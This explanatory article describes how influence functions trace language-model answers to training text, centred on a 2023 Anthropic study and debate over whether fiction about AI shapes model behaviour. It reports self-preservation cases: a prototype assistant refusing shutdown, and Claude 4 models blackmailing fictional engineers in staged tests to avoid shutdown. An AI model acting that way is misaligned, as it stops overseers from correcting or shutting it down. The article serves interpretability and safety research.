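# Influence-function evidence that larger language models generalize from more abstract training text

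## What training data attribution can say about a model's answers

Training data attribution estimates which training texts contributed to a given output of a model. Its mathematics comes from statistics, where researchers in the 1970s wanted to know whether a few data points had an outsized effect on the result of an analysis. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic applied it to four large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude. They estimated which passages did most to raise the probability of particular answers. The largest model had 52 billion parameters, while earlier work with the same technique had stopped at about 300 million. The results bear on how far a model's conduct as an AI depends on what people have written about AI, which has since become a practical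 question for AI developers.

One answer that Grosse and colleagues studied came from an early prototype of Anthropic's assistant. A person told it that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. It refused, saying it would prefer to continue existing and learning. Several different processes could have produced this reply. The model might have combined passages from its training text. It might have imitated the computers in novels that plead for their lives, without understanding why they plead. Or it might have worked out that a system can't achieve anything once it is switched off, and refused as part of a plan. The researchers thought sophisticated planning rather implausible for models of that time, but the reply alone doesn't rule it out.

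Collecting more of a model's replies is of limited help in explaining them, because a model that planned well enough could give exactly the harmless answers its users wanted to see. In the talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) argued that telling apart competing explanations for a model's answers requires looking beyond its inputs and outputs.

### How a model comes to give an answer

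A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. It writes an answer by repeatedly adding a likely token to the sequence and redoing the calculation. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers used in this calculation.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token in an enormous collection of text. After every batch, the training program shifts the parameters slightly in a direction that would have made the real next tokens more probable. It finds that direction from a gradient, which lists how fast a quantity that depends on the parameters would rise or fall as each parameter increased. The gradient therefore shows which parameters to raise and which to lower to change the quantity. Each passage affects the model through these shifts, but they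 combine with the shifts from a vast number of other passages, so nobody can simply look up where an answer came from.

A pretrained model can continue a recipe, a court judgment or a conversation, and it has no fixed character. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, using example conversations and feedback on its answers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and later training as bringing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. This distinction matters for the shutdown answer because the assistant that gave it had gone through the later training, whereas Grosse and colleagues computed the influence of pretraining text on pretrained models.

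Measuring a training text's influence on an answer requires a number for how strongly the model favours that answer. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so researchers use its logarithm, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. If a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the answer has a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. A training text that raised the log-probability by 0.69 would double the answer's probability. The model computes each token's probability given the prompt, but the sum includes only the answer's tokens.

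### From an answer back to its sources

Hammoudeh and Lowd's (2022) survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, reduces training data attribution to the question of how each training example affects the model. The effect is counterfactual, meaning how much the answer's probability would have differed if a text had been removed from the training data or included one more time. Attribution differs from searching the data for text that resembles the answer, because a close match can have contributed little and a text that shares hardly any words with the answer can have contributed a good deal. Influence can also be negative, which means the text makes the answer less probable.

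Attribution can help decide between the rival explanations because they predict different influential texts. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, sets out the reasoning. If a model answered by splicing training passages together, the influential passages should include statements nearly identical to those in the answer. If the influential passages share the answer's subject or situation but few of its words, the model has probably acquired a more general concept that connects them. Researchers therefore look for two kinds of link between a training text and an answer, token overlap (shared words or word pieces, regardless of topic) and thematic relation (a shared subject, situation or kind of reasoning, with few shared tokens).

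Planning is harder to detect this way. Grosse and colleagues reasoned that if the refusal came from planning, texts about complex plans might appear among its influences, and they found none. They called this weak evidence against planning. A general planning skill could depend on many texts, each with too little influence to reach the top of the list. Attribution is therefore better at distinguishing copying from imitation than at distinguishing imitation from planning. Even when it works well, it identifies the influential text but not what the model learned from it.

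### Retraining and gradients

The methods fall into two families. Retraining-based methods train the model again on changed data. The simplest, leave-one-out retraining, removes one text and measures what changes. Others retrain on many different subsets of the data and estimate each text's contribution by comparing the results. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text for *Alignment Pretraining*, and report that each run took the equivalent of about 20,000 hours on one H100, a processor widely used in AI. Leave-one-out retraining would need one such run for every text examined. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes the approach as requiring too much compute to be practical even for small models.

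Retraining tests a text's influence directly, but its results can also be hard to interpret. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that a training run's random seed, which determines settings such as the starting parameters, can considerably change a text's measured influence. They add that the joint effect of related texts is often much larger than the sum of their separate effects. If a thousand stories share a plot, removing one may change almost nothing, even though the model learned the plot from them.

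Gradient-based methods estimate how retraining would have changed a model, without actually retraining it. Roughly, they compare the gradient for a training text with the gradient for the model's answer. If the parameter changes that make the text more probable would also make the answer more probable, the text counts as having helped. Influence functions, which are one such method, use a formula for how the trained parameters would change if one text had slightly more weight in training. The formula gives an influence score, which is the estimated change in the answer's log-probability from one more copy of that text. This takes far less computation than retraining, but *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) notes that such methods typically require substantial computing power and access to the model's internals, which outsiders who can only send prompts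 to a commercial chatbot do not have.

### The 2023 finding and the claim built on it

Grosse and colleagues compared influence scores across models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the most influential training passages mostly shared words with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. In the largest model, they more often shared the answer's theme. The passages that most influenced that model's refusal to be shut down were largely science fiction about humanlike AIs.

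A stronger claim would be that larger models are more likely to apply descriptions of AI to themselves. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), published a month after the Anthropic study, goes partway towards this claim. It examines models' ability to use training documents whose connection to the prompt is far from obvious, and cites the Anthropic study as evidence that this ability grows more sophisticated with size. The paper treats the ability as a building block of situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge that it is a model and whether it is being tested. It does not credit existing models with that knowledge, and judges that pretrained models at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, have at best a weak form of it.

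If the stronger claim is right, the stories and warnings people write about AI could shape how later systems behave. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this worry as a possible self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a system learns from its training text that powerful AI tends to be misaligned (to act against its developers' intentions) and then behaves that way. In staged tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) offer a similar explanation for this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They conclude that safety training had not covered such situations and that the models fell back on expectations about AI from pretraining, most likely picked up from science fiction.

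Others doubt that pretraining matters so much. Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that the later stages of training shape a model's values much more than pretraining does. They observe that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be, not like the Terminator. Alexander Turner, the DeepMind researcher whom Tice and colleagues credit with the term "self-fulfilling misalignment", described the idea as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

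### Self-application, demonstration and description

Much of this disagreement depends on what it would mean for a model to apply a text to itself. Self-application here means that a model acts on what its training text contains about AI systems because it treats itself, or the assistant it writes for, as one of them. Berglund and colleagues borrow an illustration from philosophy in which Brad Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He now knows a fact about Brad Pitt, but he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. A model could likewise have learned a great deal about how AI systems behave without any of it affecting its output through self-application.

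The definition covers the assistant as well as the model because, according to Marks and colleagues, the assistant is a character whose part the model writes. For the science fiction to matter, the model may only need to classify that character as an AI, without holding any view about itself.

The form of the training text also matters. A demonstration shows an agent acting or speaking, as in an imagined short story where a technician reaches for the switch and the greenhouse computer begs, "Please, not before the tomatoes are in." A description states how such agents behave, as in this invented line from a trade magazine: "AI systems that manage greenhouses tend to resist shutdown before the harvest." Both texts convey the same behaviour, but a model could use them differently. Given a prompt with a similar scene, it can imitate the story by producing a similar plea. The magazine line contains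 no plea to imitate, so to use it the model has to treat a speaker in the prompt as one of these AI systems and apply the general statement to that speaker.

Behaviour that comes from descriptions alone is therefore better evidence of self-application than behaviour that echoes a story. Berglund and colleagues showed that descriptions can be enough in principle. They trained models on sentences stating that a fictitious chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, without any examples of it doing so. Under suitable training conditions, the models replied in German when a prompt asked for Pangolin's answer. However, the prompt told the models which chatbot to play, so they did not have to work that out themselves. Grosse and colleagues attribute the shutdown answer and others like it to both imitation of examples and learning from explicit descriptions.

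### Three claims to keep apart

Discussion of the 2023 study easily slides between three claims:

- Larger models draw on more abstract text.
- Larger models draw more on text about AI.
- Larger models act on text about AI because they class themselves as AI.

The claim about abstraction does not depend on examples about AI. One of the study's queries (a query is a prompt paired with the answer whose sources one wants to find) was a school arithmetic problem about a girl selling clips. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top-ranked training passage was irrelevant apart from the word "clip", while for the 52-billion-parameter model it explained the reasoning behind a similar problem. A model could generalize more abstractly in this sense without any special tendency to draw on writing about machines.

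Whether larger models draw more on text about AI depends heavily on which answers are examined. The shutdown query is a conversation with an AI about its own end, so a model that matches themes instead of words will draw on fiction about doomed computers simply because the themes match, just as it will draw on arithmetic text for an arithmetic query. The second most influential passage for the largest model was about a man close to death in a desert and did not involve AI. To show that larger models are influenced more by text because it is about AI, researchers would need queries for which passages about AI and passages about people were equally relevant, and would then check whether the share of AI text rose with model size.

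An influence score estimates how much a training text affects a model's answer, but not how, so it can't show whether the effect depends on the model classifying itself as an AI. A novelist can borrow from Arthur C. Clarke to write a convincing speech for a frightened computer without believing she is a computer. One test would be to keep the threat of death in the prompt but make the speaker human. If a passage about a lonely ship's computer raised the probability of the human's plea as much as the AI's, the passage would be working through the theme of survival, whether or not the speaker was an AI.

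Experiments that alter the training text can establish that writing about AI changes what a model does, which influence scores can only estimate. Tice and colleagues varied the amount and tone of such writing in pretraining, and the choices their models made when acting as an AI assistant changed accordingly. All of those models had 6.9 billion parameters, so the comparison cannot show whether the effect grows with model size.

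## How an influence score is defined and computed

For simple models, the formula for an influence score agrees well with the results of actual retraining. Neural networks violate two assumptions used to derive the formula, so researchers who apply it to a network estimate something slightly different from the effect of retraining. They also need further approximations to make the calculation feasible.

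### From extra weight to a change in probability

Let θ stand for the full list of a model's parameters, and L(z, θ) for its loss on a training text z. A language model's loss is minus the log-probability of the text's tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions. Training on N texts aims to minimize the average loss,

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ),

where Σ means adding up over all N texts. Assume for now that training finds the one setting of the parameters, θ₀, that makes J as small as possible.

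If one text z is given a little extra weight, ε (epsilon), training minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding one more copy of z, and setting it to −1/N amounts to removing one. The best parameters depend on ε, and statisticians call this function, θ(ε), the response function. Leave-one-out retraining finds a point on it directly. Influence functions use only the rate at which θ(ε) changes at ε = 0 and extrapolate in a straight line to 1/N.

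The speed follows from the fact that the gradient of an objective is zero at its lowest point. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters, this gives

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

When ε rises slightly above zero, the extra text pushes the parameters away from θ₀, and they settle where the slope of J has grown enough to cancel the push. How far they move depends on the curvature of J, meaning how quickly its slope changes. The Hessian, H, is a matrix that records this curvature. It has a row and a column for each parameter, and each entry gives the change in the slope for one parameter as another increases. Differentiating the equation at ε = 0 gives H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ₀) = 0, or

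dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. In a model with a single parameter, multiplying by H⁻¹ would just mean dividing by the curvature. The steeper the valley, the less the same push shifts its lowest point.

The remaining step turns this movement of the parameters into a change in the answer. Let f(θ) be the log-probability of the answer given the prompt. The chain rule multiplies each parameter's effect on f by the speed at which that parameter moves, and adds up the results. If q is the gradient of f, and g is the gradient of the training text's log-probability (which equals −∇L, so the minus signs cancel), then

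influence score = (1/N) q · H⁻¹g,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The factor 1/N is the same for every text and does not affect the ranking, so the example below leaves it out.

### Common and rare patterns

In a hypothetical model with two parameters, an answer has gradient q = (1, 1). The curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, and changing one parameter does not affect the slope for the other. The task is to rank two training texts, A and B.

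| Training text | Gradient g | Plain dot product with q | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1/1 = 1 |

Comparing gradients alone ranks text A first, but the influence score ranks text B first because it also accounts for curvature. A parameter has high curvature when changing it would worsen the model's predictions on much of the training data. The first parameter might help with something that occurs everywhere, such as ordinary word order. Text A has a large gradient on it, but many other texts do too, so another copy of A would barely change it. The second parameter might serve a pattern that few texts contain, such as a machine asking to stay switched on. Little else in the training data constrains that parameter, so text B changes it more.

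Leaving out the curvature changes which training sequences rank as most influential. Grosse and colleagues ranked 100,000 training sequences by their influence on the sentence "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index" in their 810-million-parameter model. With plain dot products, only 10 of the top 50 sequences contained any of the sentence's key words, such as "inflation", compared with 36 when the curvature was included.

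However, giving rare patterns more weight does not favour meaning over wording, because a text can score highly just for containing an unusual phrase. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes a later method, TrackStar, that estimates curvature partly from the queries of the task under study, to reduce the weight of features that all the queries share, such as a template. Estimating curvature from those queries alone gave too much weight to whatever was rare in the task.

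### A definition that suits neural networks

The derivation assumed that training reaches a unique minimum. Large networks have so many parameters that many settings can fit the training data equally well. The loss then has zero curvature in some directions, so H has no inverse and the result of retraining depends on where it starts. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money and to keep the model from fitting quirks of its training data. At that point the gradient is not zero, and the curvature can be negative in some directions.

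Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining to five sources. Three arise because influence functions estimate a different quantity. They start from the trained model instead of a fresh one, keep the parameters close to where they were, and leave out the improvement that a model that had not finished training would gain from more of it. The other two are approximation errors, one from the straight-line assumption and one from approximating the inverse. In small networks for tasks that included image classification and language modelling, the first three sources accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate this different quantity, and rejected critics' argument that they are inherently fragile.

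They named the quantity that influence functions do approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Here θ₀ stands for the parameters wherever training actually stopped. For each ε, the PBRF gives the parameters near θ₀ that minimize

(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θ₀) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The middle term is the extra weight on text z, as before. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how much the new parameters' predictions on training text i differ from those of θ₀. For a language model, keeping it small means training the model to reproduce its own earlier predictions. If θ₀ gave the word "switch" a probability of 0.3 at some point in a text, this term favours parameters that still give it 0.3, whichever word actually came next. The last term penalizes the squared distance from θ₀, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty.

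With no extra weight on z, θ₀ minimizes this objective exactly, even if it did not minimize J. The derivation therefore works again, and leads to

influence score = (1/N) q · (G + λI)⁻¹g.

G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which replaces H. It combines how strongly each parameter affects the model's outputs with how sharply the loss curves as those outputs change. It treats the parameters' effect on the outputs as linear, and its curvature is never negative. Adding λI (I is the identity matrix), which is called damping, raises the curvature by λ in every direction, so the inverse always exists. Dividing by a curvature of 0.001 would magnify a gradient a thousandfold, but with a λ of 0.5 the factor falls to about 2. The 10 and 1 in the two-parameter example already include damping.

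The choice of how much damping to use affects the ranking. In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) estimated that the Gauss-Newton curvature of Llama-1, a language model with 7 billion parameters, was about 1,600 in the steepest direction and about 0.000006 on average. They illustrated their method with a damping term λ of 5. At that setting, the damped curvature is close to 5 in nearly every direction, so the formula behaves like a plain dot product except along the few steepest directions. Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of that layer's average curvature, which allows rare patterns to gain far more weight.

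*Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence for the PBRF. That is true for an infinitely small extra weight on a text. For a whole extra copy, the score is a linear extrapolation and the true response may be nonlinear, so *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) treats the score as a first-order approximation. Bae and colleagues found that the error from this linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more training examples, so adding up the scores of a thousand stories about AI would poorly predict the effect of removing all of them.

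The PBRF is also local, meaning it describes small adjustments to a finished model. Suppose some stories early in training led a model to form a new internal mechanism that it used for everything it learned later. Adding one more copy of those stories at the end might change very little. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss such developments. A high score is therefore evidence that the finished model is sensitive to a text, which is weaker than evidence that the model first learned the behaviour from it.

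### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

A matrix G covering all 52 billion parameters of the largest model would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Earlier studies used an algorithm called LiSSA, which iteratively approximates the needed product of the inverse and a gradient. It often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient, and must be repeated for every query. Klochkov and Liu later made LiSSA more practical by deriving its settings from the curvature, and their code can run it on 7-billion-parameter models with four A100 processors.

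Grosse and colleagues instead used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). This method fits a simplified version of G once for each model and reuses it for every query. The simplification has three parts.

EK-FAC ignores the curvature between parameters in different layers of a language model, which leaves a separate block for each layer. Grosse and colleagues computed these blocks only for the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. They treated the rest as fixed, including the attention layers that carry information between tokens, and acknowledged that this probably misses some influence. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, later compared the two kinds of layer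 and found that MLP parameters contributed proportionally more. This makes leaving attention out more reasonable, though it still contributes something.

**Kronecker factors.** Even one block is too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries. The gradient for each weight is the product of the signal coming in and the gradient at the output. EK-FAC assumes that the two are statistically independent, so it can describe them with separate matrices, one 1,000 by 1,000 and the other 4,000 by 4,000, which have 17 million entries in total. The Kronecker product of these matrices, which multiplies each entry of one by the whole of the other, approximates the block. Inverting this approximation requires inverting only the two small matrices.

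An eigenvector of a curvature matrix is a direction in which the curvature acts independently of the other directions, and its eigenvalue is the amount of curvature in that direction. The Kronecker approximation makes every eigenvalue of the block the product of one eigenvalue from each small matrix. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but estimates each eigenvalue separately, as the average squared gradient along its eigenvector. The program computes these gradients for next tokens sampled from the model's predictions instead of the real next tokens.

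To apply the inverse, the program rewrites a gradient in terms of these directions, divides each component by its eigenvalue plus λ, and converts the result back. The two-parameter example is the same procedure with the parameters themselves as the directions.

In a language model, the gradient for a text is a sum over the text's tokens, which are related to one another. Grosse and colleagues nevertheless fitted the small matrices as if the tokens were independent, then used the full sums when correcting the eigenvalues. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they also split each small matrix into two blocks to save memory. In a trial on the 810-million-parameter model, splitting the matrices changed the scores only slightly.

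Bao and colleagues extended the formula from pretrained models to models that have had further training, by assuming that this training keeps the parameters close to their pretrained values. Their score uses two curvature matrices. One is used to estimate how a pretraining text shifts the pretrained parameters, and the other to estimate how that shift changes the final model. They applied the score to dolly-v2-3b, a public model trained to follow instructions. Grosse and colleagues did not have this extension, so their scores concern how the pretrained model became able to produce an answer, not why the final assistant produced that answer rather than another.

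### Searching the training text

Using EK-FAC, the program applies the inverse to the query's gradient once, then takes the dot product of the result and each training sequence's gradient. The training gradients are now the main expense. Computing them for the entire training data would cost as much as pretraining the model, which Grosse and colleagues estimate at millions of dollars, and a simple search would repeat the work for every query. They tried two ways to reduce this cost.

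In one approach, Grosse and colleagues first filtered the data by keywords using TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard search technique. It gives each token a weight that falls as more documents contain it. Under their formula, a token found in 1,000 out of a million documents gets a weight of about 6.9, and a token found in 990,000 of them gets about 0.01. Passages that share many rare tokens with the query rank highest. The researchers kept the top 10,000 passages for each query and computed influence scores only for those.

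Keyword filtering works well for finding copied text, because a near-copy of an answer would contain its rare words, but it works poorly for finding thematic relations. The filter can remove a story that has the right theme but different vocabulary before anyone computes its influence, which would make a model's sources look more like word matches than they are. Some thematic matches still pass the filter. For the shutdown query on the largest model, the top passage among the filtered candidates was a monologue about chronic illness in which the writer's brain, stomach and bowels argue with one another.

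The other way was query batching, which avoids filtering. A training sequence's gradient does not depend on the query, so the program can compute it once and compare it with dozens of queries before discarding it. All the query gradients must stay in memory, and each is about as large as the set of parameters it covers. Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed each layer's part into a matrix of rank 32, which is a sum of 32 products of one column of numbers and one row. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, storing only the columns and rows takes 160,000 numbers instead of 4 million. The compressed gradients gave almost the same scores as the full ones.

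Grosse and colleagues used batching to scan at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. They estimated that 5 million sequences would be enough, for most queries, to find as many highly influential sequences as keyword filtering had. The scan covered only a fraction of the pretraining data, so "most influential" means most influential among the sequences searched. They think they probably missed more influential ones.

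Later methods further reduce the computation. TrackStar randomly projects the gradients in each block of layers down to 4,096 dimensions, and *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes TrackStar's results on pretraining data as promising. Grosse and colleagues had doubted that anyone could shrink gradients to a few dimensions without losing too much, because dividing by the curvature makes most directions roughly equally important. Another approach uses the fact that the formula gives the same result if the training text and the answer are swapped. Researchers can therefore train a model to unlearn the answer and see which training texts it then predicts worse, without computing gradients for the training texts.

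### Splitting a score by layer and token

Because EK-FAC ignores the curvature between layers, an influence score is the sum of separate contributions from each layer. Suppose the two parameters in the earlier example belonged to different layers. A text with the gradient (2, 1) would get 0.2 from one layer and 1 from the other, for a total of 1.2. Many earlier studies saved computation by measuring influence for the final layer only. Grosse and colleagues found that influence in the 52-billion-parameter model was spread about evenly over the layers on average, so a final-layer score would have missed most of it.

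A text's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so a passage can be shaded by how much each token contributed. The shading is easy to misread. A token's contribution comes from predicting the token after it, so if the name "George" matters in "President George Washington", the shading falls on "President". Attention layers also gather information from the whole passage at particular tokens, so a heavily shaded word may only be where the model stored that information. In a passage about the composition of water, the word "of" was heavily shaded. Grosse and colleagues then estimated the effect of erasing individual tokens, and got the more sensible result that "water" and "hydrogen" mattered. The ordinary shading is better for finding the sentence or paragraph that matters than the exact word.

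Grosse and colleagues also used token contributions to filter sequences. Some high-scoring sequences got nearly all their influence from a few tokens, and these often looked irrelevant to the query. The researchers measured this concentration with a ratio that equals 1 when one token carries all the influence and about 0.04 when 512 tokens share it equally. They marked sequences with a ratio above two thirds as spurious and usually displayed the highest-ranked sequence below that limit. They do not know whether the excluded sequences reflect errors in the method or real influence. When choosing which passage to display for the smallest model's answer to the arithmetic problem about clips, they also skipped five higher-scoring sequences that merely repeated tokens such as "add".

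### Reading the scores

A score is a change in log-probability, so a score of s multiplies the answer's estimated probability by eˢ. A score of 0.1 multiplies it by about 1.11, a score of 1 by about 2.7, and a score of −0.1 by about 0.90. In one query, an assistant turns down a deal to be slightly harmful now in exchange for being more harmless later. The passage shown as most influential for the largest model scored 0.126, an estimated increase of about 13 percent in the answer's probability.

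Such an increase is small compared with how improbable any long answer is. If a model gave each token of a 60-token answer a probability of one third, the answer's log-probability would be about −66, and a passage with a score of 0.1 would raise it to −65.9. Length also makes scores for different answers hard to compare, because Grosse and colleagues sum the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Klochkov and Liu average them instead, so the same effect on a 60-token answer would give a score 60 times smaller.

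Most sequences have very little influence, and a few have a great deal. Grosse and colleagues scored more than 5 million unfiltered sequences and found that, for most queries, the 500 highest scores roughly followed a power law. A statistical test rejected the power law for two of the eight queries they checked. Under a power law, each doubling of the score threshold cuts the number of sequences above it by the same factor. For example, if 100 sequences scored above 0.02 and 30 scored above 0.04, about 9 would score above 0.08. Large scores are therefore rare but much more common than under a bell curve, so the unsearched part of the training data could well contain a sequence that scores higher than any in the published lists.

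For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this a very crude measure because it leaves out negative influence, and they suspect it understates the concentration. But no single sequence came close to explaining an answer. Across the eight queries whose distributions they plotted for the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many texts. In a scan of 5 million sequences, the top 1 percent is 50,000 sequences, so a list of the ten most influential shows very few of them.

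## What changed between small and large models in the 2023 study

Grosse and colleagues, who published their study in August 2023, described the effect of model size as one of its most consistent patterns. Their conclusion that larger models generalize more abstractly covers several observations. The training passages that influenced the largest model included some that shared the answer's theme and others that used the same reasoning or algorithm. English passages also influenced answers in other languages, and for the more demanding queries, influence came mainly from the middle layers. The evidence is better for some of these observations than for others, and a few of the study's results show the opposite pattern.

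### Models, queries and printed passages

The four models range from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They came from earlier research at Anthropic and were separate from the models behind Claude. The researchers gave every model the same prompts and answers, so differences in the results between two sizes cannot come from different answers.

None of the four models wrote those answers. Many came from conversations with Anthropic's prototype assistant, which ran on a larger model than any of the four. Others were ordinary sentences that the researchers split into a prompt and an ending. A small model might never have produced some of these answers. Its influential sequences are those that would make the answer somewhat more likely, however unlikely the answer was at first. Grosse and colleagues are unsure how far their conclusions apply to the assistant's own model, because the patterns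 vary so much with size.

The study lists 29 queries. Seven ask for simple facts, such as what water consists of. Five involve mathematics, programming or physics, six are famous quotations, and two are translations between English and Mandarin. In six others, the assistant talks about its goals or design as an AI, or makes plans as an AI might. The remaining three are an answer full of deliberate falsehoods, a coded message and a prediction about technology.

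For each query, the researchers read the top of the ranked list, sometimes as far as the hundredth entry. They usually printed one cropped passage each for the smallest and largest models. By default they chose the highest-ranked passage they had not marked as spurious, but in several cases they chose a lower-ranked one because it was a better illustration.

The printed passages show what the difference looks like, but the researchers' descriptions of whole lists of passages are better evidence of how common it was. The two middle-sized models appear in only a few of the comparisons, so most of the evidence for a trend comes from comparing the smallest model with the largest.

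### Shared themes

In the query about trading a little harm now for more harmlessness later, a user tells the assistant that it has separate helpfulness and harmlessness modules, and that the helpfulness module proposes the deal. The assistant calls the deal a terrible idea that would lead to a race to the bottom.

For the smallest model, the printed passage is an online comment about parody and misinformation that shares only the phrase "a race to the bottom" with the answer. For the largest model, the top passage is an article about designing the objectives of AI agents. Its example is a cleaning robot that damages the floor by trying a wire brush on a stain, and later nearly throws away an office plant because it has never seen one. Like the answer, the article is about how a badly chosen objective can lead an AI system to do harm, but it does not describe modules or trades.

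In another, humorous query, a user claims to have a rare condition that makes the brain read every text as its opposite, and asks for false answers. When asked who the prime minister of Canada is, the assistant names the singer Justin Bieber. It says he made the rock band Nickelback the official government band and replaced hockey with "ball-in-a-cup".

All of the smallest model's top 50 sequences contained keywords such as "Nickelback" or "Ball-in-a-cup" and had no deeper connection with the answer. The one printed in the paper is by a fan, or perhaps someone mocking the band, who wanted to remix a Nickelback song to show how similar the band's songs sound. When Grosse and colleagues looked at which tokens carried the influence, they found it concentrated on the shared words, although the sequence is arguably sarcastic and so resembles the answer in tone.

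The largest model's top 50 influential sequences were satire about British and American politics, fake news articles, and parodies of public figures or cartoon characters. The example printed in the paper is a comic article about Brexit in which villages on a Scottish island behave like sovereign states, and one agrees to supply North Korea with peat in exchange for kimchi. Grosse and colleagues take this as a sign that only the larger model can generalize the abstract context of parody.

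The parody query is better evidence than the trade query that the larger model's influences go beyond topic. The Brexit article has a different subject from the parody answer and resembles it only in genre, since both present invented, absurd politics as serious. The cleaning-robot article has the same subject as the trade answer, so a good search engine might have found it. The study also describes 50 sequences per model for the parody query, but mainly one passage per model for the trade query.

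The same broad pattern holds for the answers in which the assistant refuses to be shut down, plans to make paperclips or says it wants power.

### Shared reasoning

The arithmetic problem about clips comes from GSM8k, a public collection of school-level word problems. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the answer shows the steps for finding the total. The passage printed for the smallest model comes from a lawsuit over an elevator accident, in which the parties disagree about whether the clips that should have held the elevator car count as safety devices.

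The passage printed for the largest model explains the friendship paradox, the observation that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. It counts the friends of four girls, adds up the numbers and divides to get an average. This is much closer to the answer than a lawsuit is, but some tokens still overlap, since "friends" appears in both the problem and the answer. The highest-ranked passage, which lacks this overlap, is a transcript of someone working through exam questions, including one that uses trigonometry to find how far a car is from a building. It shares little with the clips problem except that a person solves a question with numbers in it aloud, one step at a time.

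That similarity does not show what the model learned from the passage. The model might have learned arithmetic, or the habit of setting out a solution in steps. Either would raise the probability of the answer about the clips, and the score does not distinguish between them.

The programming queries include a better test of shared reasoning because the researchers removed surface clues by replacing the meaningful names in fragments of well-known algorithms with single letters. One fragment is a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by checking the middle item, discarding the half that cannot contain the number, and repeating. The prompt ends just after the program finds that the middle item is too small, and the answer has to supply the next step.

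The smallest model's printed passage repeats the letters A, B and C. Its top 100 sequences included real program code, though less of it was related to searching. The largest model's printed passage is a binary search in Java, a different programming language, with ordinary names. The answer moves the lower boundary with "C=A+1", while the Java program does so with "left = mid + 1", which shares hardly any tokens with the answer's line besides the symbols.

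However, this match for the same algorithm ranked third among the largest model's influences for the query. The top passage was a Python program for processing test results, which the researchers connect to the query through its if-else statements. The second was a Java program that sorts a list, a related task that uses a different algorithm.

### Influence across languages

A query and a training sequence are less likely to share words when they are in different languages. Grosse and colleagues therefore took two English queries, the answer about shutdown and the statement that water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen, and translated them into Korean and Turkish. For each of the four models, they took the ten most influential English sequences for the original query and measured how much the same sequences influenced the translations.

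In the smallest model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries. The influence grew with each increase in model size. Grosse said in his talk that in the largest model, it was as strong across languages as within English. Of the study's main comparisons of influential text, only this one covers all four sizes, so it is the best evidence for a gradual trend. However, it used only two queries, two languages and ten sequences for each model.

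Each model was tested on its own list of ten sequences, which affects how to read the result for the shutdown query. The smallest model's English sequences mostly contained phrases such as "continue existing", which do not occur in a Korean translation, so their influence was bound to disappear. For this query, the translation test largely confirms that the smallest model's influences depended on English wording and that the largest model's did not.

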